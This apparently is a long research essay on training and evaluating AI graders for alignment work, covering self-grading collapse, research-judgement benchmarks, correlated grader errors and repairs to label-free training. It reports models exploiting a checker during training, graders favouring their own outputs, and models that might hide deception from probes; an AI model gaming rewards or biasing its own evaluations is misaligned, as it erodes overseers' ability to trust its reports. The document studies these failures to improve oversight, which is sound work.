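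Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models answered questions with the new facts, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the old and the new one. An AI grader in this state could approve a research plan that relied on a superseded result, even if it would never cite that result itself.

The gap also shrank when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers to school math problems that the models themselves had approved. It fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of every size. By then the models could no longer tell most of their remaining mistakes from correct answers. They also became less likely to get at least one answer right in many attempts, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers. Further training can still make a model more certain, but the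 model can learn little more from its own grades.

The gap is larger when the grader is stronger and smaller when the writer is stronger, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot. This is a problem for the staged plan, in which each agent helps to assess a more capable successor. Song and colleagues found that a positive gap is not guaranteed when the grader is weaker than the writer.

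Self-grading can keep working through long training when solutions are easy to check. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and each model checked its own solutions, which takes only arithmetic. The accuracy of the reward fell around step 200 as the model exploited the checker, but then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Some judgements in alignment research are this easy to check, but many are not.

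### One project, four kinds of judgement

A single research project contains judgements of very different kinds, and it helps to sort them by what could show them wrong:

- A machine can check some of them, by running a test or repeating a calculation.
- An expert can check others, at a cost in time and money.
- Later events settle others, for example when the next model arrives.
- Nothing available settles the rest before someone has to act on them.

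Suppose an AI agent working on deception detection trains a probe, a small classifier that uses the activity inside a language model to tell deceptive answers from honest ones. The agent reports that the probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and only 1% of honest ones, and that it beats a baseline that uses only the text.

| Judgement | What could show it wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The code does what the write-up describes | Tests and a rerun | Checkable by machine |
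| The probe's lead over the baseline is not due to chance | Repeated runs with new random seeds | Checkable by machine |
| The baseline had a fair chance | An expert who spends several days improving it | Checkable by an expert at a cost |
| The examples contain deception | An expert who reads them and tries other explanations | Partly checkable by an expert |
| The probe will also work on the next model | The next model | Settled later by events |
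| The result makes the next model safe enough to deploy | Nothing before deployment | Settled by nothing available |

A program can rerun an experiment and calculate how much the results vary, but somebody has to ask for the reruns. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design and interpret machine-learning experiments, with a separate agent writing the code. The strongest human researchers in the comparison first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. A developer can easily fix this by requiring reruns.

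Checking whether the baseline is fair takes more work. If the agent tried forty versions of the probe and one version of the text method, the comparison favours the probe even if every number is correct. A program can count the attempts, but only someone who knows the field can judge how well the text method would have done with equal effort.

The examples of deception are harder still. Researchers often produce them by telling a model to lie, so the probe may detect obedience rather than an intention to deceive. An expert can test for this by including honest answers that also follow unusual instructions. Other flaws are easier to overlook. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. An expert who finds the file can correct the experiment, but no expert can currently confirm that staged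 lies resemble those of a future model that deceives on its own initiative.

Later events would show whether the probe works on the next model, provided someone can identify that model's lies by other means. Science has often relied on this kind of correction. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could safely wait for that correction, but in alignment the event that exposes a mistake may be the harm that the research was supposed to prevent.

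The last judgement is what the result means for deployment. Suppose the new model deceives its users once in every 10,000 answers. A million answers then include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe flags 95 of them along with about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If the model deceives once in every 100 answers, about half of the alarms are real. Nobody knows the true rate before deployment, or whether a model trying to hide its deception would still produce the activity that the probe detects. An AI grader can judge what the result means, but no observation available before deployment could show that judgement to be wrong.

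The four classes call for different uses of AI grading. Where a machine can check the work, its result can replace the AI grader's score as the reward, and He and colleagues point out that a compiler does not become a weaker checker as the model improves. Where experts can check, they can grade a sample and stop training when their grades diverge from the AI grader's. Where events settle a judgement, they can also show when to stop, but only as fast as they happen. Where nothing settles a judgement, a developer cannot know when to stop, which is a strong reason not to train on those grades at all.

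The sorting has to apply to individual judgements, because a task that looks easy to check can depend on judgements that are not. Bowkis and colleagues note that automated red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, looks easy to check but involves choices about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. Lacking a measure of success may also make research harder for the models. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Relative to the same human baseline, two Claude models used their computing time about half as efficiently as they did with the scoring function, or slightly worse. With only four tasks, the drop could have been due to chance.

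### Training on checkable stand-ins

If no check is available for a judgement, a developer can train a model on a similar task that can be checked, and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. As a substitute, the developer could train the model to predict the results of honesty tests that researchers have already run. A program can score the predictions against the recorded results, so the reward doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. A model that learns to predict the results well might also learn what makes models honest or dishonest, which would help it design new experiments.

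Models already have some skill at predicting research results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) built a system that reads two research ideas and predicts which will work better. On unpublished projects, whose results it could not have seen in training, it was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on finished results could match or beat frontier models at this. The paper proposes using such forecasters as reward models for AI agents, but it has not yet shown that they help anyone choose better ideas. It also covers only language-processing benchmarks.

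Jaffe and Sherburn set a more precise version of the task. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same project. The researchers divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in the project. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical experiments give slightly different results. The best models have closed about half the gap between these figures. However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately designed all the tasks to have a clear score and quick feedback.

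It is hard to confirm that the skill transfers. A direct test would score the model on the true task, but if anyone could do that reliably, there would be little need for a stand-in. High accuracy on the stand-in does not confirm transfer. If an honesty test mostly measures how cautiously a model phrases its answers, a forecaster could predict the results perfectly by learning to recognise cautious phrasing. It would then design experiments that also measure caution. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can be no better than the evaluations behind it.

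They see two ways forward. One is to develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will transfer. The other is to get better at judging the true task, at least well enough to check whether the training worked. Both need practice material with known answers, for which they suggest two sources. The first is tasks that are hard for a layperson to judge but easy for an expert. Researchers can train or supervise a model using only laypeople's judgements, then ask the expert how it did. The second is finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. Researchers could give a model the notes and code from halfway through such a project and see whether it reaches the right conclusions.

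Experiments like these could show that some stand-ins fail, which would be valuable in itself. Success would be harder to interpret, because every practice task has an answer that an expert or later events can supply. Success would show that a skill transfers to judgements of that kind, but we would still be assuming that it transfers to judgements that nothing can settle, such as what a probe's accuracy means for deployment.

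## Testing an AI grader before relying on it

A developer can test an AI grader only on judgements that already have trusted answers. That leaves out the judgements that nothing can settle before deployment, but a grader that does badly where the answers are known is unlikely to do better where they aren't. The test goes in this order:

1. Collect judgements of the kind the grader will make, with labels that the developer has reason to trust.
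2. Estimate how often qualified people agree with those labels.
3. Measure how often the grader agrees with them.
4. Check whether the grader's errors become larger or more common among the outputs it scores highest.

The result of each step affects how to interpret the next. A grader that matches an expert's choices 60% of the time performs well if experts match each other 62% of the time, but poorly if they match 95% of the time. Even a grader that is usually right can be wrong about the proposals it rates highest, which are the only ones a research programme will act on.

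### How researchers labelled 92 pairs of proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) took the first three of these steps for proposals in AI safety research. They started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test does not cover. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by the same model, cut these to three per question. This left 135 proposals on 45 questions.

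Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, graded the proposals. Four of them worked on each question, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and stating how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The pairs did not confer with each other, so Baig and colleagues could use one to check the other.

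Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, researchers who reported strong confidence matched the other pair's preferences 68% of the time, while less confident researchers stayed close to chance.

The benchmark includes only the clearest cases, where one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores after the discussion. Few pairs written for the same question met this standard, so Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. The final set has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, with no proposal appearing more than ten times. Each pair is labeled with one researcher's choice.

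Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment could settle some of those. In another 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. No experiment would resolve that, so the labels partly reflect what these ten people value.

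An AI grader used as a filter would also have to grade the unclear cases that the benchmark leaves out. The researchers disagree too much on those cases for their answers to serve as a standard.

### What 77% agreement means

To estimate how well people do on the 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers who had not spoken to the labeller. They picked one of these researchers' scores at random for each proposal, then checked whether the labeller's choice in each pair had the higher score. It did 77% of the time across the 85 pairs without ties. This is probably a slight underestimate, because people use a five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the labeller was 83%.

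Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two researchers each find it with probability *a*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that *a* is about 87%. A perfect grader would match the labels about 87% of the time, so a grader can score above the human figure of 77%. But the calculation assumes that the researchers make mistakes independently. If they share a mistaken assumption, they will agree on wrong answers, and their accuracy could be much lower than their agreement suggests. All ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field.

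### How the models did

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time. The worst managed about 41%. With only 92 pairs, the standard error of the best score is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percentage points. The 95% range is roughly twice that on either side, from 50% to 70%. The true range is somewhat wider, because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

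Picking the best of 19 models also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be between 40% and 50%. Still, Fable 5 was probably doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions.

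Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, compared with the half expected from guessing.

The likely cause is a habit the models learned in training. Under the rubric, researchers and models were not supposed to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. On pairs written for the same question, 42% of their explanations relied on the question, compared with 5% on the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A consistent error like this does more harm in a filter than guessing, because it promotes the same kind of weak proposal every time.

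The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could plausibly produce. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents, so strong general abilities do not guarantee good judgement of these proposals.

### Too little time, and no outcomes

One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models deliberated enough to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to grade 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per pair. A funding body that spent ten minutes on each application would also make poor choices, so the test may understate how well both people and models can grade proposals.

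The conditions also favoured the people, who could talk to a colleague before giving a final answer. Without that conversation, they agreed no better than chance. The result shows that single models do worse than researchers who have discussed a proposal, but not how two models would do after a discussion. Fable 5 improved with longer reasoning, which suggests that more effort could help some models.

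A deeper problem is that the labels are preferences. Nobody carried out the 50 proposals, so nobody knows which would have produced useful results. Expert opinion can be a poor guide to how well an idea will work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

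### Four standards of good research judgement

Three more benchmarks from late 2026 test research judgement against something other than preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal uses measured results, Kanke's benchmark uses the outcomes of experiments that the models proposed, and *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the papers that researchers went on to publish.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What counts as right | Main result |
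|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Picks the better of two safety proposals | The choice of a confident researcher | Best model 60%, researchers about 77% |
| TasteVal | Designs a series of experiments on a set problem | The measured score of the final solution | Best model needs less than half the experts' computing time |
| rTaste | Proposes five experiments, forecasts their results and ranks them | The results, and three AI auditors' verdicts on them | Rankings beat a random pick, but not clearly the order of writing |
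| IdeaTaste | Writes proposals from the literature up to 2025 | What researchers published in 2026 | Ideas match at 18% of the human level |

The models look best on TasteVal. Its main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert on a task needs 20 hours on a chip to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of the average human attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have grown more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

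TASTE and TasteVal measure different skills, so their results can both be right. In TasteVal, the model receives a fixed problem and a numerical score, and it sees the result of each experiment before designing the next, so it can recover from a bad choice within hours. A model that filters proposals has to judge them before anyone runs the experiments, and it may never receive results for the ones it rejects.

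In rTaste, the models had to choose what to study. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Each model, working alone or as a team of copies, proposed five small experiments per paper. For each experiment, it specified in advance what result would count as success and estimated the chance of getting it, and it ranked the five. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment. AI auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new.

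The models' first choices matched the experiment that the auditors valued most more often than a random pick would, but they were not clearly better than taking the experiment that the model had written down first. Kanke therefore detected no benefit from the separate ranking step, which is the step an AI filter performs. The models may still have judgement, because a model may write its best idea first. Their forecasts were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had read only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments.

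Even a measured outcome depends on how someone defines success. Four sets of proposals for one of the papers each included a test of the hypothesis that a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. All three AI reviewers read all four results as support, but only three of the tests passed. Those three required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth required 8. A grader that predicted only passes and failures would get credit for guessing the threshold.

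IdeaTaste compares whole populations of ideas. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature published by the end of 2025. Zhong and colleagues then compared these proposals with the papers of 2026 on five elements, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and gave more weight to rarely shared elements. The models reached 18% of the human level, which is the degree to which the 2026 papers match one another. The models often found the same problems as the researchers, but seldom the same concrete approaches.

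This standard rewards proposals that resemble what a field is already doing, so it could penalize good ideas the field has overlooked. Zhong and colleagues tested for this by asking experts to review AI proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals whose ideas matched no published paper did worst, so most were probably weak ideas rather than good ones the field had missed. However, the reviewers could share their field's blind spots. The models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest models might do better.

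Of the four benchmarks, only TASTE concerns proposals for safety research, and it doesn't include the results of carrying them out. A developer could collect such results by running a random sample of safety proposals and having experts grade the finished work. This is feasible for small studies, since each experiment in rTaste got at most 45 minutes on a single machine. Larger research directions, whose value may take years to become clear, would still have only preferences as labels.

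### Errors among the highest scores

All these figures are averages over many proposals, but a research programme acts on the few that the grader ranks highest. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 has a feature that the grader overrates so much that the proposal beats any ordinary rival, whatever its merits. A benchmark of 50 proposals has only about a 5% chance of including one. If the grader picks the best of 10 proposals, one with this feature wins about 1% of the time, and the developer may never notice the problem. If the grader picks the best of 10,000, the pool will contain about ten such proposals and one of them is almost certain to win, which makes the grader nearly useless even though its average accuracy is the same.

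Good presentation could be such a feature. In the blinded reviews for IdeaTaste, AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A grader that rewards good presentation would therefore overrate AI proposals in particular. Kanke also cites evidence that models are strongly biased towards approving a proposal when asked whether it is sound. A test in which the grader only picks the better of two proposals would miss this bias, because a grader can rank a pair correctly and still approve both.

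TASTE may itself show how AI graders perform on proposals near the top of the quality range, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already helped to select its proposals. That selection removed most of those with weaknesses obvious to the model before any researcher read them, so the remaining differences were more likely to be ones that models overlook. Models might do better on unselected first drafts, but a programme that already filters its proposals with AI needs to know how its graders perform on the ones that pass the filter.

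A developer can test the grader by having it pick the best proposal from groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, then having experts grade the winners without knowing which group each came from. If the grader is sound, the experts' grades should keep rising with group size. If they level off or fall while the grader's scores continue to rise, the developer has found the point beyond which choosing from larger groups does not help. The experts grade only the winners, so even the largest groups add little to their work.

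### Graders that check each other

A developer with an unreliable grader may hope to get better results by adding more graders and taking a vote. If five graders are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five judgments are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to about 84%. If the five always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 70%.

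Real graders fall in between. Suppose 20% of the proposals contain a trap, such as an impressive method that does not answer the research question, and each grader judges only 10% of these correctly. Each grader judges 85% of the other proposals correctly, and apart from the trap their errors are independent. Each grader's average accuracy is still 70%, but the panel behaves very differently.

| | Independent errors | A shared trap |
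|---|---|---|
| One grader is right | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of five is right | 84% | 78% |
| Majority of a very large panel is right | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| The verdict is right when all five agree | 99% | 75% |

The last row matters most in practice because people tend to trust a unanimous panel and check only split votes. That is sensible when errors are independent, but with a shared trap, a quarter of the unanimous verdicts are wrong and go unchecked.

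Measurements suggest that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using another company's model as the second grader therefore helps less than one might expect.

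To measure overlap on its own tasks, a developer can compare how often two graders are right or wrong together with how often this would happen by chance:

overlap = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two graders are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be right on 49% of cases and both wrong on 9%, so they should be right or wrong together on 58%. If they are actually right or wrong together on 79%, their overlap is (0.79 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.5. An overlap of 0 means their errors are independent, and 1 means they always succeed or fail together.

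In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of this measure that also accounts for the probabilities models give to each answer. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, each new generation of graders will be more accurate individually, but combining their votes will improve accuracy less.

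The same convergence appears in research choices. For one paper in rTaste, the four larger models, working alone and as teams, all wrote down the same experiment first. If they had voted on what to study, the result would have been unanimous but little more informative than one model's choice. A whole body of studies can also share assumptions, which are harder to see there than in a single vote.

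### Preference for a model's own work

A grader may also favour outputs from its own model or from similar ones. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that judges also gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Removing the author's name from a research plan may not help, since the bias does not depend on the name.

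Expert grades are needed to separate a grader's bias toward its own plans from real differences in quality. Suppose experts prefer model A's plans to model B's in 55% of pairs, and model A, acting as the grader, prefers its own in 70%. The bias is then 15 percentage points. Without the experts' figure, the 70% could mean that model A writes much better plans.

In a recent evaluation reported by Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and used one of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, to judge the resulting papers. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, with 11 papers free of breaches of scientific integrity. The runner-up had six such papers, and six of the systems had none. Scientists who checked the verdicts agreed with them about the direction of the research in every case, but about scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. Bias toward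 its own papers is unlikely to explain all of GPT-6 Astra's lead, but the ranking alone cannot show how much, if any, it explains.

rTaste tested six models, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among its three auditors. Averaged over solo and team work, those two proposed the most experiments that counted as sound, valuable and new. They may be better at proposing experiments, since the auditors did not know who had proposed what and the ranking of the larger models varied from paper to paper. Grades from human experts on even a few dozen of the experiments would help show whether they are better or favored their own proposals as auditors.

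### What a reviewer should ask to see

Before a developer uses an AI grader to select proposals, a reviewer should ask for:

- **Labels from the same kind of work.** These should include unclear cases and proposals that have already passed any earlier filter, along with a figure for how often experts agree on them. Narrowing the error range from 10 points to 5 takes about 370 pairs. The 92 pairs in TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time, so at the same rate the larger set would take about 360.
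- **A comparison with simple rules.** The grader should beat a random pick, the longest proposal and the one written first.
- **Expert grades of the winners.** The developer should test the grader on groups as large as those it will choose from in practice.
- **Results by author, and overlap by panel.** The reviewer needs to know whether the grader favours its own model's work and, if there are several graders, how far they make the same mistakes.
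- **A plan for the rejects.** If the programme runs a small random share of the rejected proposals anyway, it can find out what the filter is missing.

By these standards, no model in TASTE is ready to choose between safety proposals on its own. The low end of Fable 5's range is 50%, and combining five graders with its measured accuracy would raise accuracy to only 68%, even if their errors were independent.

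Stronger evidence is needed if a grader's scores will be used for training, because the model being trained will start to produce outputs unlike any in the test. A reviewer should ask for expert grades on outputs from the middle and end of a trial run. High agreement between the grader and experts at the start may not last, and agreement among AI graders during training cannot replace expert grades. The developer should also have another model search for bad outputs that the grader scores highly, and report how many attempts it needed. If it finds one within a few hundred attempts, the model being trained is likely to find it too.

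The reviewer should also see a rule for when to stop training, set before training starts and based on the experts' grades, not the AI grader's. The experts must therefore keep grading throughout the run.

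## Repairs to label-free training and what they leave unfixed

Developers can use expert grades to decide when to stop training against an AI grader, and a few trusted labels to decide when to stop training on votes. Researchers have found several other ways to delay or prevent collapse, and in mathematics some of them work as well as training on true labels. However, most of these repairs depend on features of mathematics that research often lacks, such as short final answers and easy checks.

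### Stopping early, and slowing the feedback

Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the best version. Even 50 problems are enough to detect a model that answers 1 to everything. A gradual decline takes more labels to detect, because with 100 problems an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Stopping early preserves only the gains made so far, which on the DAPO problems brought the model to 75% of the final performance of one trained on true labels.

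Labeling research plans would take more work than labeling problems that have an answer key. The same key works for every version of a model, but each version writes new research plans that experts have to grade. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study spent ten minutes per proposal. At that rate, testing ten versions on 100 plans each would take about 170 hours. The developer could also use those grades to correct the AI grader.

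A second repair takes the votes from a fixed earlier model, which made Shafayat and colleagues' training much more stable. But the labels stop improving, so any question that the earlier model usually got wrong keeps its wrong label. In research, this could work for a fixed set of questions with short answers, such as whether each of 500 finished experiments supports its stated conclusion. Labels fixed in advance can't cover a plan that the new model has just written. The earlier model would have to grade that plan, and the new model could learn to exploit the earlier model's mistakes.

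Starting with easier problems should also help, because votes are more often right on them. The evidence for this is indirect. Training on votes worked for longer on Shafayat and colleagues' other two problem sets than on DAPO, which is harder. But one of those sets had only 919 problems, which may be why training on it worked for longer, and training on the other eventually collapsed too. A developer can rank problems by difficulty without labels, using the share of solutions that agree, but a problem will then look easy if the model always makes the same mistake on it.

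The evidence for using small training sets is stronger. He et al. trained a model on the 40 problems of a mathematics contest, using votes instead of labels, and tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose and levelled off without collapsing, and it also rose on a second contest. This method suits a developer who wants better answers to a fixed list of questions. It would not produce a general-purpose research grader, and it can still make the model confidently wrong on any question in the list.

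Taking more votes on each problem made training collapse sooner in He and colleagues' runs. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it lasted for a full pass through the problems, about 270 steps. They attribute this to a larger vote giving a stronger signal in favour of the majority answer, which speeds up sharpening. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

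### Blocking updates on the answer

The collapse to a constant answer depends on a shortcut in which a model can earn more reward by making a common answer more likely, whatever reasoning comes before it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) blocks this shortcut by leaving the answer's tokens out of the update, though the final answer still determines each solution's reward. In a 400-token solution whose last two tokens are the answer, training adjusts the probabilities of only the first 398.

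In one further change, each solution earns a reward equal to the share of solutions with the same answer, so a minority answer still earns something. In another, the model reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer after each pair, which also counts towards the shares. Eight solutions form 28 pairs, so this adds many votes with little extra compute.

Training stayed stable on all three models that Ye and colleagues tried. Average scores on nine benchmarks were within 0.7 points of those from training on true labels, and beat majority voting by 0.3 to 2.6 points. The comparison used the best saved versions of methods that collapsed late, which favored those methods. When the model trained on the test problems themselves, the advantage over majority voting was 4.24 points.

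The reward still measures agreement, so an argument that leads most solutions to the same wrong answer earns a high reward. A reviewer's report that ends in "supported" or "not supported" has a short verdict that training could skip in the same way. A research plan has no such verdict, and if a grader overrates confident phrasing, that phrasing can appear anywhere in the plan.

### Correcting for confident mistakes

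In *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked at which wrong rewards do the most damage. In the earlier example, 60% of solutions give one wrong answer, 30% give the correct answer and 10% give something else. A majority vote rewards the 60% too much and the 30% too little, so 90% of the solutions get the wrong reward.

Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training a small model on artificial arithmetic problems. They added errors to the true rewards at a fixed rate and varied the mix. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones, because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer, whereas a missed reward only weakens the push towards a correct one. In ordinary training on votes, errors became more frequent over time, and a growing share of them were rewards for wrong answers.

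Their repair pools the answers of two models. It mixes the all-or-nothing vote with a reward based on each answer's share, and it trains on fewer of the majority's solutions when the pooled confidence is low. At the end, it merges the two models into one. In the example, share-based rewards alone would still favor the wrong answer, which would earn 0.6 while the correct one earned 0.3. Adding a second model that gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 20% of the time could reverse that order, because the pooled shares would be 45% for the correct answer and 40% for the wrong one.

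On six mathematics benchmarks, the starting model averaged 25.7%. Majority voting raised this to 33.0%, the pooled method to 37.5% and true labels to 38.9%. Removing the second model from the pooled method lowered the score more than removing any other part.

Using the model to judge its own solutions lowered the average to 13.4%, about half the starting level. This matters for research because plans have no final answers to count, and judging is the main alternative to voting. However, the model was small and specialised in mathematics, and current models are much better judges.

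Pooling works only where the two models make different mistakes, which a developer can confirm only on questions with trusted answers.

### Letting a proof checker decide

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use votes only to choose which answer to check:

1. The model writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate.
2. Software translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and looks for a proof.
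3. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts or rejects the result.
4. If Lean accepts it, the solutions with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0.
5. If there is no accepted proof, a fallback rule sets the rewards.

Running only one check per problem saves compute. The fallback is necessary because a failed check does not prove the answer wrong, as the search may have missed a proof. Giving every solution zero reward would be safe, but the model would learn nothing from the problem. Rewarding the majority answer after a failed check badly hurt two of the three models. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2, compared with 41.4 for majority voting alone, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 28.3, compared with 32.6.

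Chen and colleagues chose a fallback that takes a vote among the minority answers. Suppose five solutions give the unproved answer A, two give B and one gives C. With their settings, each A solution receives a reward of about −0.002, each B solution receives +0.108 and the C solution receives −0.204. The rewards add up to zero, and the rule no longer favours A. However, it still relies on a vote, so if C is correct, it penalises the only correct solution.

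Chen et al. and Ye et al. tested the same three models on the same nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Agreement, with no updates on the answer | 35.2 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
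| Votes and a proof checker | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The proof checker did about as well as true labels, even though only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. For a language model acting as judge, the figure was 75.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute the proof checker's errors to the translation into formal statements. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

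That weakness would be much greater in alignment research. A theorem about a training method, or a claim that a program meets a precise specification, can be stated formally, but the claim "this probe detects deception" cannot, because nobody has a formal definition of deception. A developer could choose a narrow definition and prove a result about it, but a person would still have to judge whether the definition captures what matters.

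### Why checking a sum is different

In an experiment by He and colleagues, two small models checked their own solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, without a separate checker. The models were trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on another 1,000. The model had to confirm that each proposed solution used only the given numbers, used each exactly once, was valid arithmetic and equalled the target. Both models learned more this way than from a reward for confidence.

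He and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the check. A model trained to follow instructions improved with both. A version without that training improved only with the set that told it to reject anything that was not an arithmetic expression and not to look for its own solution.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 7 and 25, the target is 46, and the model proposes 25 + 3 × 7. The checker multiplies 3 by 7, adds 25 and compares the result with the target. It uses only the puzzle and the proposed solution, and the four conditions together determine whether the solution is correct. A more capable model's solution is no harder to check than any other.

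A research claim differs in all these respects. The write-up of the deception probe doesn't include the forty versions the agent tried and discarded, or the probe's performance on a model that doesn't exist yet. A reviewer can check a study for known flaws, but a study that passes may still have a flaw that nobody thought to list. Finding that flaw often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it, so a model that made the mistake is likely to miss it when checking. More capable researchers also tend to make subtler mistakes.

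Parts of a research project resemble Countdown in that a model can check them. It can check whether the percentages in a table match the raw counts, or whether the test data also appears in the training data. Training on those checks could make an agent's work more accurate, but passing them would not show whether the agent was studying the right thing.

### A warning measure that needs an answer key

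He and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how well a model will withstand training on its own votes. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer.

In the example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, reward accuracy is 10%, because only the "other" answers correctly earn 0. The average over many problems falls below 1% only if nearly every problem has a wrong majority answer and nearly every solution either matches that answer or is correct. The measure therefore registers collapse long after a developer should have stopped training.

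The test is meant to compare models before a full training run. The developer trains each model briefly on votes, with settings that make collapse come quickly, and sees which lasts longest. The seven models tested by He and colleagues lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The trials used about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion for training all seven on true labels.

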